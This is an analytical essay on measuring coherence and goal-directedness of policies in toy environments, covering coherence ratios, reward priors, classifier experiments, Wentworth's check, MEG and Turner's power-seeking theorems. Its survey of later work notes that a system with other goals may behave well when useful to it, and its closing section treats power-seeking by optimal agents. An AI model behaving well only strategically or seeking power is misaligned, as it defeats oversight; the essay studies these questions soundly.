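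Even on the single-agent maps, optimal agents are no more likely to end up in the bright cells than in the others. In the 220-cell grid, a patient agent with IID rewards settles in each cell with probability 1/220, whether that cell is a dead end or a central junction. Agents pass through central cells more often because those cells lie on more of the shortest routes.

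## Ten-state random environments: what samples of policies show

Somebody designed every environment so far to make a point. If the layout is random as well as the reward, it is less obvious that optimal policies will look different from random ones. Xu, Ngo and Soto tested this in *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, and Xu and Rivera report the same experiments along with further tests in a larger environment. (The calculations in this section are original unless a source is named.)

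### Ten thousand environments

The experimenters generated 10,000 deterministic environments, each with ten states and four actions, and set γ to 0.9. Every state has at least one self-loop, an action that lets the agent stay.

They drew the rewards by uniform sparsity sampling (USS). For each environment they picked a number k between 1 and the number of transitions, gave k randomly chosen transitions a reward between −1 and 1, and gave the others zero. They then computed an optimal policy in half of the environments and picked a random policy in the other half. A classifier had to tell which policies were optimal without seeing any rewards. It received one or more of these sets of features:

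- The policy itself, with the list of all transitions and the discount rate.
- For each starting state, the number of steps before the policy enters a loop, and the length of that loop.
- For each starting state, whether the policy stays there forever, and the total number of "out-arrows" of the states it visits. A state's out-arrows are the states that the agent can reach from it in one step.

The number of self-loops was the best predictor of a policy's source, followed by the number of out-arrows and then the distance to a loop. Policies with more self-loops were less likely to be optimal, while those with more out-arrows were more likely. Combining features raised the accuracy by only about 0.01 to 0.04, and a small neural network did little better than logistic regression, which adds up weighted features. The accuracies themselves appear only in graphs. Xu, Ngo and Soto found roughly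 similar results when they replaced USS with URS.

These classifiers don't estimate the coherence ratio of an individual policy. If a classifier sees only a feature F, such as "stays in three states", the best odds it can give are

P(F | USS) / P(F | UPS),

which is the average coherence ratio of the random policies that have this feature. Two policies that stay in three states get the same score, even if one is optimal for many reward functions and the other for none.

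Xu, Ngo and Soto also tried to train a classifier to distinguish USS policies from URS policies, and failed. They found this a little surprising, because the same features had distinguished each kind from random policies. But they also report that USS and URS gave approximately equal coherence ratios. The odds of USS against URS are the quotient of those two ratios, so they were close to 1 for almost every policy, which left little for a classifier to learn.

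### Fewer self-loops, but still a loop at the end

The finding about self-loops is compatible with the earlier result that patient agents often travel to a good state and stop there, though the two seem to conflict. The classifier counts self-loops across all states, including those that the agent leaves or never visits.

Suppose that in each of the ten states, one action lets the agent stay and the other three lead to randomly chosen other states. If every transition has a reward and the agent can get from any state to any other, a very patient agent heads for the loop with the highest average reward, wherever it starts. It chooses to stay in at most one state, whereas a random policy does so in 2.5 states on average.

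| | Random policy | Optimal policy, γ → 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of states in which the policy stays | 2.5 | about 0.8 |
| Probability of ending in such a state from a given start | 0.69 | about 0.8 |
| Probability that all ten starts lead to the same loop | 0.09 | 1 |

The two values of 0.8 are rough estimates that treat the loops' average rewards as independent. The optimal policy has far fewer self-loops than a random policy but is somewhat more likely to end in one. A random policy's self-loops are scattered around the environment, and it gets stuck in the first one it reaches.

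The last row suggests that whether all starts lead to the same loop predicts optimality better than the number of self-loops does. In this idealised setting, we are right 95% of the time if we call a policy optimal whenever all starts lead to the same loop, compared with 88% if we call it optimal whenever it stays in at most one state. The experimenters' features include the distance to each loop and its length, but not whether two starts lead to the same one.

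At γ = 0.9 the contrast is weaker, because a nearby loop can be better than a distant one with a higher reward. An agent that can get 0.7 per step by staying where it is will not take two steps with rewards of 0.4 to reach a state that gives 0.75 per step, because those two steps lower its discounted average to about 0.68.

### What the out-arrows measure

Xu and Rivera take the out-arrow result as a sign that goal-directed policies seek power, and Xu, Ngo and Soto say "with weak confidence" that it fits the idea that such policies keep their options open. The feature is a poor test of either claim because it adds up the out-arrows of all the states that the policy visits. With four actions, a state has at most four out-arrows, and most states have three or four, so the sum depends mainly on how many states the policy visits, which can be anything from one to ten.

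The total therefore mostly measures how many states the agent visits. A policy that stays in its first state might score 4, and one that passes through two other states before stopping might score 12, even if all three states offer the same number of choices. To test for a preference for options, we would need to calculate the average number of out-arrows per visited state, or compare the chosen next state with the rejected ones.

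The experiments also differ from the theorems that the experimenters cite, which put rewards on states instead of transitions. Xu and Rivera suggest that power-seeking policies may tend to avoid self-loops. With rewards on states, however, a patient agent that can stay in any state always ends in a self-loop, and the corollary from the Pac-Man example implies only that it usually avoids any particular one. Longer loops can beat self-loops in these experiments only because the rewards are on transitions. So the self-loop result has the sign we should expect, but it doesn't confirm the theorems.

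### Environments where optimal policies look random

The same experimenters found a contrary result in environments with less structure. In one version, they drew the next-state probabilities for every state and action from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random probabilities that add up to 1. They then kept the environment fixed, drew 10,000 reward functions and computed an optimal policy for each.

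The resulting policies looked roughly uniformly distributed. The most common policy appeared only one to three times, and making the rewards sparser did not make the distribution less even. Xu and Rivera report a similar but slightly weaker result for deterministic environments in which each action leads to a random state.

The paper doesn't give the size of these environments, and what the test could have detected depends on it. If there were again ten states and four actions, there were 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 policies. In 10,000 draws from a perfectly uniform distribution, the most common policy would appear twice with probability 86% and three times with probability 14%. Suppose instead that the optimal policies are spread evenly over a tenth of the possible ones, so that those have a coherence ratio of 10 and the rest have a ratio of 0. The most common policy would then appear three times with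 probability 70%, and four times in nearly all other cases. A top count of three is therefore compatible with a strong tendency.

The test does rule out a single dominant policy. If one policy had a probability of 1 in 1,000, it would appear about ten times on average, with only a 1% chance of appearing three times or fewer. But such a policy would have a coherence ratio above 1,000.

A top count of one, meaning that no policy appeared more than once, is harder to explain. If all 1,048,576 policies were equally likely, we would expect about 48 pairs of identical policies in the sample, and the probability of no repeats would be about 10⁻²¹. An uneven distribution makes repeats more common. If a sample really contained no repeats, its environment must have had many more policies, probably tens of millions, and the test was even weaker.

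The number of identical pairs would have been a much better statistic. Its expected value is

(10,000 × 9,999 / 2) × the sum over π of P(π | URS)²,

and multiplying this sum by the number of policies gives the average coherence ratio of a policy drawn by URS. In the example with a tenth of the policies, we should expect 477 pairs instead of 48. Even an average ratio of 1.5 would give about 72, which is more than three standard deviations above the uniform value.

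The distribution over policies is still likely to be nearly uniform in the Dirichlet environments. Every action can lead to every state, so the agent's choice has little effect on its future. With ten states and a flat Dirichlet distribution, the immediate rewards of a state's four actions differ at least five times as much as the values of what follows. The agent therefore mostly takes the action with the highest immediate reward, which is close to what happens at γ = 0, where URS and UPS agree.

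Deterministic environments restrict the optimal policies more, because a patient agent ends up in the same loop from every starting state if it can. When every action leads to a random state, about 37% of random policies also do this, so the restriction alone gives URS policies an average coherence ratio of at least 2.7. When every state has a guaranteed self-loop, only 9% of random policies do this, and the average ratio is at least 11. Random policies are easier to recognise in this case because they have many places to get stuck.

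Even with an elevenfold concentration, the most common policy would usually appear only three or four times in 10,000 draws. By that standard, the environments in which the classifiers succeeded could also have looked roughly uniform. Optimal policies can be easy to recognise even when no individual policy is common, as long as they share a feature that most random policies lack.

### Do short-sighted policies score low?

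A policy could be optimal for many reward functions and still be harmless if it pursued only the next reward. Xu and Rivera give what they call a loose argument that such myopic policies have low coherence ratios. Suppose a policy takes action a in state s because a has the highest immediate reward there. If the policy is also optimal, they argue, the reward for a must be very high, so many other policies that take a in s will be optimal too. The probability is split among all these policies, so the myopic policy's own probability is low.

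The argument doesn't work under URS, where only one policy is optimal, however high the reward for a is. A high reward for a determines what the agent does in s but creates no ties between its actions in other states. There are 4⁹ = 262,144 policies that take a in s, but the random baseline also divides its probability among them, so this number cancels in the ratio.

With random rewards on transitions, short-sighted agents (γ = 0) have the same distribution over policies as UPS, so their coherence ratios, calculated at a higher γ, average 1. The average for policies drawn by URS at that higher γ is above 1 unless all policies are equally likely, and is 1.27 in the two rooms at γ = 0.9. Short-sighted agents therefore score lower on average, but only because their policies are as varied as random ones. A short-sighted agent that happens to settle in room A still gets 1.36, the same as a far-sighted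 agent that goes there deliberately.

When the rewards are attached to rooms, even this difference disappears, because short-sighted and patient agents both settle in the better room and have a ratio of 2. A policy only specifies actions, so it can't show how far ahead an agent looked when both kinds of agent would choose the same actions.

The experimenters also mention preliminary evidence that coherent policies pursue long-term reward, at least when the discount rate is as high as 0.9. But they computed the optimal policies at that discount rate, so those policies necessarily gave later rewards heavy weight.

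### Wentworth's consistency check

In the comments on the first post, John Wentworth proposes a test of far-sightedness that needs no reward prior. He explains it more fully in *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (2024). Suppose an agent cares only about the state in which it ends up at some later time. The value of a state is then the highest value among the states that the agent can reach in one step:

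V(s, t) = max over actions of V(next state, t + 1).

This is the Bellman equation, the standard equation for optimal values, without its usual term for the immediate reward. It holds whatever the agent's final goal, because the goal affects only the values at the last step. We can therefore ask whether a policy is consistent with any such values.

Wentworth's example in the comments is the "alternate" policy from the two rooms. The agent leaves A for B when it could have stayed, which suggests B is worth more, and leaves B for A, which suggests the opposite. If the agent never chooses a lower value over a higher one, A and B must have equal values. But if all values are equal, every policy satisfies this rule, so Wentworth excludes this trivial case or requires the agent to randomise when it is indifferent.

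The immediate reward matters because it can explain any behaviour. When someone replied to Wentworth that every policy is consistent with some value function, he answered that this is true only if the equation includes a payoff at every step. A reward for each move would then explain the alternation. In *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, he says that even a rock's behaviour is consistent with maximising short-term utility.

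Another commenter proposed a numerical measure, which takes the eigenvalues of the policy's matrix of transition probabilities and adds up the absolute values of their real parts. A low total means the policy quickly reaches a steady state. For a deterministic policy, only the loops contribute to the total. A single self-loop gives the lowest possible total, 1, and every additional loop adds at least 1. The two rooms are small enough to compare all these measures directly.

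| Policy | States in which it stays | Separate loops | Coherence ratio, rewards on transitions, γ = 0.9 | Coherence ratio, rewards on rooms | Wentworth's check | Eigenvalue total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 2 | 2 | 0.12 | 0 | Fails | 2 |
| Settle in A | 1 | 1 | 1.36 | 2 | Passes | 1 |
| Settle in B | 1 | 1 | 1.36 | 2 | Passes | 1 |
| Alternate | 0 | 1 | 1.17 | 0 | Fails | 2 |

Wentworth's check agrees with the coherence ratio when rewards are on rooms. When rewards are on transitions, the two disagree about "alternate", because an agent may then like crossing for its own sake. Counting only self-loops would make "alternate" look like the most goal-directed of the four policies.

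The check is much weaker over a long period. With two or more steps left, both rooms have the same value because the agent can still reach the better one in time, so only the last move has to go to the better room. A policy that changes over time could move the agent around arbitrarily for most of the period and still pass.

A reply in the comments suggests a version that accounts for time, in which only terminal states have rewards. The first check is whether the policy always takes the shortest path to the terminal state it chooses. The second is whether, for each pair of terminal states, the policy always prefers one unless the other is at least k steps closer, for some fixed k. The third is whether these preferences give a consistent ranking.

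A fixed k is the right thing to look for because the agent discounts future rewards. If the two terminal states have positive rewards X and Y, with X larger, the agent should go to Y only when it is at least log(X/Y)/log(1/γ) steps closer. For X = 1, Y = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, this is about 6.6, so the agent goes to X unless Y is at least seven steps closer. The commenter would allow a few contradictions, so that a nearly consistent policy still gets a good score.

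These results depend on the shape of the environment. A comment on *Coherence of Caches and Agents* considers forest-shaped environments, where the agent can never return to a state and there is at most one path between any two states. Every deterministic policy counts as coherent there, because we can give high values to the states on the policy's path and low values to the others, and there are no loops that could make these values contradict each other. The commenter points out that text generation has this shape if each state is the text so far and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word), so every language model would count as coherent.

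The coherence ratio has a similar problem. Suppose the text has a fixed length and any token can follow any other. We can then turn any deterministic policy into any other by swapping branches of the tree, which doesn't change an IID reward prior. All policies therefore have the same probability under URS, and every coherence ratio is 1 at any discount rate. We can't use either measure to distinguish purposeful text from gibberish unless we describe the states differently or use a prior under which similar texts have similar rewards.

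### The taxi experiments

Xu and Rivera also tested their method in Taxi, a standard reinforcement learning environment with 500 states and six actions. A taxi has to pick up a passenger and deliver them to the right place. They replaced the usual reward with random rewards on states. Under URS every state had a reward, and under USS 99% of states had a reward close to zero.

Finding exactly optimal policies was no longer practical, so they trained agents by Q-learning, which gradually estimates the value of each action in each state. They trained 50 agents on URS rewards and 50 on USS rewards, for 10,000 episodes each. They then trained neural networks to tell the two sets of policies apart, and others to tell URS policies from random ones. These networks used the graph of states and actions, so they could in principle learn features that nobody had chosen by hand.

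The best networks predicted the labels well, but the experimenters kept every network with a test loss below 0.6. A network that always answers 50% has a loss of 0.69 on the usual scale, so some of the networks they kept may have been only slightly better than guessing. With just 100 policies for training and testing, choosing networks by their test loss also makes that loss a less reliable guide to how well the networks will predict labels for new policies.

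They then gave the networks three kinds of new policy. Agents trained on the normal Taxi reward looked strongly like URS policies rather than random ones. Policies improved by a search algorithm looked roughly as goal-directed, though the networks' classifications were less confident. For the third kind, the experimenters changed trained Taxi policies so that the taxi moved in about half of the states where it had stayed put. They expected this to lower the score, because optimal policies should stay in states with high rewards, but the score rose.

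This fits the ten-state result, where fewer self-loops also made a policy look more like URS, although they call it surprising. Picking up and dropping off a passenger usually have no effect in Taxi, so a random policy stays put in at least about a third of the states. A network could learn to recognise random policies from these self-loops alone.

Another test supports this explanation. The experimenters changed 70 to 80 actions in each trained policy so that the taxi got stuck in loops and the policy failed Wentworth's check. The networks gave the altered policies about the same scores as the originals. They then changed every action in a policy except those that kept the taxi in place, and again the score did not change. The experimenters conclude that the networks were measuring how often a policy keeps the taxi in place, not its consistency in Wentworth's sense.

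Xu and Rivera call the generalisation tests "inconclusive" and put them in an appendix. An earlier account of the Taxi work, from April 2024, was more favourable, reporting that the classifiers' scores matched intuition, including for the deliberately spoiled policies. That account used a different sparse prior, with rewards only on terminal states. The paper's verdict is better, because changing every move did not change the score, which is strong evidence that the networks had learned a shortcut.

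The experimenters considered whether Wentworth's definition might be the problem. They measured how far an agent's estimated values were from satisfying his equation, which leaves out immediate payoffs, while the agent trained on the normal Taxi reward. The gap grew, which they take as a sign that the equation is a very strong assumption.

We should expect this growth from the reward itself. If all the estimates start at zero, as they usually do, they satisfy the equation before the agent has learned anything. After successful training, the gap for each action is the size of its immediate reward. Taxi gives −1 for an ordinary move and −10 for an illegal pick-up or drop-off, so the average gap should approach about 4. The measurement shows that Taxi has immediate rewards, but not whether the trained agent plans consistently.

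### Work since 2024

No replication of the ten-state experiments seems to have appeared by October 2026. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* keeps the deterministic setting and places value only on the final state. Most of the later empirical work measures goal-directedness in language models, where nobody can list all the policies.

Xu and Rivera trained versions of the language model Llama-2-7B with feedback either on every token or on a few random ones, and showed that a classifier could tell the versions apart from their internal activations. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises their claim that sparsity corresponds to goal-directedness, and argues more generally that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The ten-state results give further reason to doubt the claim, since USS and URS policies were nearly indistinguishable. In the language model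 experiment, "sparse" also describes how much feedback a model received in training, which need not match how many outcomes its goals involve.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* scores a model relative to its capabilities, so a model can be fully goal-directed on a task it fails, and a score above 1 means the experimenters underestimated its capabilities. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that as systems improve, good behaviour becomes weaker evidence about their goals, because a system with other goals may behave well when this is useful to it. The coherence ratio has the same limitation, because it depends only on what a policy does.

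## Grid worlds with sparse or simple goals: how the prior changes the answer

People usually describe a goal by naming the few things that matter, such as reaching a door or keeping off a road. A uniform draw instead gives every state or transition its own unrelated reward, so anyone who wanted to write the result down would have to list every number. Xu and Rivera prefer simple reward functions, because a sufficiently convoluted one can explain any behaviour. (The calculations in this section are original unless a source is named.)

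USS uses sparsity as a stand-in for simplicity, since specifying rewards for a few transitions takes less information than specifying them for all. USS is also expected to produce far-sighted policies. These are the reasons for a second proposed measure of goal-directedness, P(π | USS)/P(π | URS), which is meant to show how sparse a policy's goals are, given that the policy is already coherent to some degree.

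A sparse reward function isn't always simpler than one that gives a nonzero reward on every transition. "Minus 1 for every step" covers every transition in five words, and it takes longer to specify arbitrary rewards for five arbitrary transitions. A more direct way to favour simple reward functions is to weight each one by 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the length in bits of its shortest description, so every extra bit halves the weight.

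### The fork with one rewarded state

In the fork, left leads to the ending L, and right leads to a hub with exits to A, B and C. Suppose we pick one of the six states at random, including the start, give it a reward of +1 or −1 with equal probability, and give the others zero. The table shows the better first move for each of the twelve equally likely reward functions.

| Rewarded state | Reward +1 | Reward −1 |
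|---|---|---|
| Start | Tie | Tie |
| Hub | Right | Left |
| L | Left | Right |
| A | Right | Tie |
| B | Right | Tie |
| C | Right | Tie |

Left is strictly best in two cases, right in five, and the other five are ties. In each tie, half of the optimal policies go left, because the same hub actions are optimal whichever way the agent starts. Drawing uniformly among the optimal policies therefore gives

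P(left) = (2 + 5/2)/12 = 0.375.

This holds at every discount rate γ strictly between 0 and 1, because there is only one reward to collect or avoid. With dense rewards and γ = 0.9, the probability was 0.275.

The ties explain most of the difference. Left is optimal in 2/7 (0.286) of the seven cases without a tie, which is close to the dense result. Most of the ties come from penalties. P(left) is 0.25 if the reward is always +1, and 0.5 if it is always −1. An agent seeking one particular ending will usually find it on the side with more endings, but an agent that only wants to avoid A can do equally well by going to L or by going right to a different ending.

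P(left) also depends on the tie rule. If we draw uniformly from the optimal behaviours that an observer could distinguish, instead of from the optimal policies, the three left policies count as one and P(left) falls to 0.292.

Under the original rule, each left policy has a coherence ratio of 0.75 and each right policy 1.25, compared with 0.55 and 1.45 for dense rewards. Xu and Rivera's second measure, the sparse probability divided by the dense one, is 1.36 for left policies and 0.86 for right policies, so going left counts as more goal-directed on that measure. This happens because sparse rewards leave the agent indifferent more often, which moves every policy's probability towards its probability under UPS. That shift raises the second measure for exactly the policies that URS disfavours, here the left ones, even though they don't pursue simpler goals.

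### How sparse is sparse?

The effect shrinks quickly as more states receive rewards. The table below gives P(left) for a patient agent (γ → 1) when k of the six states have rewards drawn uniformly between −1 and 1.

| Rewarded states, k | P(left) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.300 |
| 3 | 0.263 |
| 4 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.250 |
| 6 | 0.250 |

If we draw k, the number of rewarded transitions, uniformly between 1 and 6, P(left) is 0.281, close to the dense value of 0.250. The experimenters also drew k uniformly in the ten-state environments, which helps to explain why their classifiers couldn't tell USS policies from URS policies. Xu and Rivera also describe a version that fixes k at 1% of the transitions, which should differ much more from URS.

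A prior weighted by description length can change the result further. Suppose every goal has the form "be in X", where X is an ending, and the description language needs one bit to name L and three bits to name each of the others. L then has weight 1/2, and A, B and C have weight 1/8 each. These weights sum to 7/8, so the agent goes left with probability 4/7, even though three of the four endings are on the right. If all four names were equally long, it would go left with probability 1/4. The swapping argument for the right-hand side required a prior that doesn't depend on which state gets which reward, and a simplicity prior usually does depend on this.

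Xu and Rivera also worry that random policies may be too easy to distinguish from sparse-reward policies, which would push a classifier's estimates close to 0 or 1. They suggest intermediate baselines. One draws a random value for every state, then a reward function consistent with those values, and then an optimal policy for that reward function. But for any set of values, we can make any policy optimal by giving its transitions exactly the rewards that produce those values and giving all other transitions less. The baseline therefore depends on how we choose among the consistent reward functions, and they don't specify how to do this.

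### Agents and devices in a grid world

*Agents and Devices* compares a very sparse prior over goals with a more structured alternative to random policies. In its setting, a triangle moves one cell at a time through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An observer has to decide whether the triangle is an agent with a goal or a device that only reacts to what is in front of it.

If the triangle is an agent, its goal is one of the four balloons, each with probability 1/4. The reward is 1 for reaching that balloon and 0 elsewhere. The agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action otherwise, and the calculation averages over all values of ε between 0 and 1. If the triangle is a device, its next move depends only on its last move and the kind of cell it faces. These have 24 combinations, and the calculation averages over all possible move probabilities for each.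 The two hypotheses start with equal probability, and Bayes' theorem updates them as the triangle moves.

Suppose a path has ten steps, with exactly one best move at each step. If the triangle always makes the best move towards a balloon, the path has probability 1/11 given that goal, and therefore at least 1/44 when the goal is unknown. A triangle moving at random would follow this path with a probability of about one in a million. Two wrong moves lower the agent's 1/44 to 1/17,820, which is still 59 times the probability under random movement, so an agent that makes some mistakes can still look like an agent.

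The experiments give these negative log-likelihoods, where a lower number means a better fit. A difference of 1 changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

| Trajectory | Device | Agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
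| Changes its target and heads for the green balloon | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

The observer is least confident about random movement, giving a probability of 92% to a device. A model that gave each of the four moves probability 1/4 would score 138.6, better than either hypothesis. The observer has to choose between two hypotheses that both fit poorly, and the device hypothesis fits slightly better.

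The trajectory with a change of target shows how much the prior over goals matters. It scores 30.3 under a prior that lets the agent switch goals with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t. If the agent must keep one goal throughout, the score is 92.1, so the same path looks like it was produced by a device.

Whether circling counts as goal-directed also depends on which goals the prior includes. None of the four balloon goals rewards circling. URS with rewards on transitions includes many reward functions that do, and in the two-room example it gave "alternate" a coherence ratio above 1. Similarly, a short rule for turning at walls predicts the wall-follower's moves without reference to a goal, though *Agents and Devices* acknowledges that the wall-follower could also be described as wanting to avoid walls.

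*Agents and Devices* also proposes a general version that weights every computable device by 2^−ℓ and can weight reward functions the same way. One possible device is a program containing a general planner and a goal, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the fixed length of the planner to the description. The evidence for agency therefore can't grow beyond a fixed limit, however long we watch. We can avoid this by also penalising devices for computing time, but then nearly everything may look like an agent, because agents aren't penalised for the time they spend planning. The paper suggests correcting this by doubling the penalty on the length of the reward function. Such adjustments could change whether a system is classed as an agent even when its behaviour stays the same.

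Vanessa Kosoy's definition, which Xu and Rivera summarise, compares the description lengths of policies and utility functions. For each utility function, it takes the length of the shortest policy that does at least as well as the observed one and subtracts the length of the utility function. The score is the largest difference over all utility functions (and all the machines that could define "length"). A high score means that a short goal accounts for behaviour that no short program could reproduce. Random policies score near zero because no goal much shorter than the policy itself describes them, and circling can't score highly because a short program produces it. Nobody can compute the score exactly, because it requires a search over all utility functions and uses an uncomputable measure of description length.

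*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether agents and non-agents can be distinguished in principle. According to the paper, describing a system as an agent is optional, and a system generally has many such descriptions. The balloon experiments are compatible with this view because their results depend on the chosen lists of goals and devices. Once those lists are chosen, however, the probabilities show which list predicts the behaviour better.

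### Evidence from goals that are hard to satisfy

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) define maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how well a goal predicts behaviour, without a prior over goals. For a given utility function, they take the most random policy that achieves each level of expected utility, from random to optimal, so as to assume nothing else about the agent. In an MDP, these policies follow a version of the softmax rule that takes later choices into account. MEG is the average log-probability that the best-fitting of these policies gives to the observed actions, minus the log-probability under uniformly random choice.

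In their simplest example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. A mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time has a MEG of 0.19, and one that always goes there has a MEG of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because reversing the goal predicts its behaviour equally well.

A constant reward makes every policy optimal, but it also gives every policy a MEG of zero. When all policies earn the same, the most random one is uniform, so knowing the reward doesn't help predict the agent's actions. A reward for doing whatever the policy does is just as trivial an explanation, yet it still gives every deterministic policy the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting utility depend only on chosen variables that exclude the agent's actions, such as the states.

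They tested the measure, MEG, in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 cells. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without falling off a cliff along the top row, while a wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. They enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four. For each goal size, they calculated the MEG of an optimal policy, once with the true reward and once with the best utility function that a small neural network could find.

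| Squares in the goal | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best utility found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

With a larger goal, more policies do well, so doing well is weaker evidence that the agent is trying to reach it. The score for the true reward falls by more than half as the goal grows from one square to three, then rises slightly at four. The second column stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewards only those squares is harder to satisfy and predicts the agent's path more precisely. The search gives only a lower bound, which is why it could score below the true reward when the goal was a single square.

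The coherence ratio is high for policies that are optimal for many reward functions, but it also gives more weight to reward functions for which few policies are optimal. If N(R) of the |Π| policies are optimal for a reward function R, then R contributes |Π|/N(R) to the average that defines each of those policies' ratios. In the fork, a reward of +1 at A contributes 6 to the one policy that is optimal for it, while a penalty at A contributes 1.5 to each of four policies.

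MEG behaves similarly in this example. For an agent that goes right and then to A, MEG is log 6 (1.79) for the goal of reaching A and log 2 (0.69) for the goal of reaching any ending on the right. Both scores equal log(|Π|/N(R)), since N(R) is 1 for the first goal and 3 for the second.

When the goal is unknown, MEG uses the utility function that gives the highest score, while the coherence ratio averages over all reward functions. In the two rooms, "stay put" has the highest possible MEG if utility can depend on actions, but its coherence ratio at γ = 0.9 is only 0.12. With dense rewards on transitions, N(R) is almost always 1, so every goal is equally hard to satisfy and the ratio depends only on how many goals a policy serves. With sparse priors, some goals are easier to satisfy than others.

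MEG also depends on which mistakes we expect imperfect agents to make. In another CliffWorld experiment, an ε-greedy policy with ε = 0.1 scored 2.4 for the true reward and 26.1 for the best utility found. A likely reason is that softmax agents rarely make disastrous mistakes, whereas an ε-greedy agent near the cliff is as likely to pick a disastrous move as a harmless one. *Agents and Devices* uses the ε-greedy model, so how bad a mistake is doesn't affect how likely it is.

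### Reward priors for training agents

Some researchers train agents using reward priors. In zero-shot reinforcement learning, an agent explores an environment without rewards, then receives a reward function and must act on it immediately. Its designers don't know which tasks it will get, so they can train it on rewards drawn from a prior. If the agent could store an optimal policy for every possible reward function, the result would be URS with the designers' prior in place of the uniform one.

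Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, studies several priors that assume little about the task:

- White noise gives each state an independent, normally distributed reward.
- A smooth prior makes large differences in reward between neighbouring states unlikely.
- A goal-reaching prior puts a positive reward on one random state and zero everywhere else.
- A scattered prior puts random weights, positive or negative, on k random states.

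With a suitable scaling, the scattered prior turns into white noise as k grows. If the data cover the fork's states equally, the goal-reaching prior gives P(left) = 0.25, and the scattered prior with one goal and symmetric weights gives 0.375, the same as USS with one rewarded state. White noise gives 0.25 for a patient agent. The smooth prior raises this to about 0.30 if each link in the fork is equally common in the data and the prior penalises almost only differences between neighbours. Under the smooth prior, A, B and C tend to have similar rewards because they all border the hub, so having three of them is less of an advantage.

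Ollivier's white noise is IID only if the training data cover all states equally. The variance of a state's reward is inversely proportional to how often the state appears in the data, so rare states get more extreme rewards. If a patient agent chooses which of three states to settle in, and one appears in the data a ninth as often as each of the others, it settles in the rare state with probability 0.43, compared with 1/3 with equal coverage.

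In practice the agent has to compress the reward function into a short code, so many reward functions share one policy. Ollivier proves that in this setting the agent should optimise the average of the reward functions its code could stand for. The same is true of any agent that must act on an uncertain reward and cannot learn more about it. The agent therefore has no reason to randomise, and if it can reach the state with the highest average reward, it goes straight there and stays.

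Severe compression can make this behaviour very narrow. Suppose the agent can reach any state and stay there, is very patient, and has to summarise the reward function in one number. For any normally distributed prior, including the smooth one, its best method is to compare two fixed states and go to the one with the higher reward. With 100 states and white-noise rewards of equal variance, this earns on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean per step, compared with 2.51 for an agent that knows all the rewards. The compressed agent always settles in one of the same two states, whereas the fully informed agent is equally likely to settle in any of the 100.

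Ollivier takes such narrow behaviour as a sign that the prior doesn't match the tasks people care about, and suggests mixing dense and sparse priors. With a goal-reaching prior, the code has to distinguish every possible goal location, so the agent can't ignore most of the environment.

*Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings* (2024) trains a neural network to compress the rewards of a random sample of states into a code, and a policy learns to act on that code. The method needs a prior over random reward functions, which the paper describes as an open design decision. According to Ollivier, the prior uses random neural networks, and it is unclear how much performance depends on this choice. Such networks usually give similar outputs for similar inputs, so we should expect them to behave more like the smooth prior than like white noise, with whole regions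 tending to have high or low rewards.

The tendency to go to one state and stay there also depends on maximising the average return. Ollivier considers subtracting a penalty for variation in return between reward functions. Under white noise, this amounts to penalising policies that concentrate their visits on a few states. If an agent knows nothing about the rewards of ten states that are equally common in the data, staying in one gives the same expected reward as dividing its time equally among all ten. But staying has ten times the variance, so with the penalty the agent would keep moving between states.

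## Montezuma's Revenge: lopsided priors, retargetability and trained agents

Most of the priors so far treated all states alike. A prior that weights goals by description length does not, and in the fork it made the agent more likely than not to go left. Turner and colleagues' theorems cover lopsided priors too, but what they prove concerns a whole family of related priors and may be false of the one we started with. A later paper extends the theorems from optimal agents to many other decision procedures, some of which learn, and applies them to the video game Montezuma's Revenge. (The calculations in this section are original unless a source is named.)

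### A vote among six reward functions

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and Tadepalli, reduces Pac-Man to three endings: the player dies at once, eats a cherry or eats an apple. If death has utility 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, an agent that maximises utility lets the ghost catch it. We can assign these three numbers to the endings in six ways, and the resulting utility functions form an orbit.

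| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote. Each member of the orbit votes for whichever side is strictly better under it, and abstains if they tie. Here fruit beats death by four votes to two. In the theorems, one side is better for "most" reward functions if it never loses this vote, whatever numbers we start from. The margin can be small. With utilities of 5, 5 and 0, the orbit has only three members. Death ties for best in two and is strictly worse in the third, so fruit wins by one vote to none.

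The orbit can also consist of priors over rewards. Suppose all rewards are independent, with death's reward uniform between 0 and 2 and each fruit's uniform between 0 and 1. Death is then the best ending with probability 2/3. The orbit has two other priors, in which the cherry or the apple has the wider range, and death is best with probability 1/6 under each. A fruit is therefore more likely than death to be the best ending under two of the three priors, but not under the one we actually hold.

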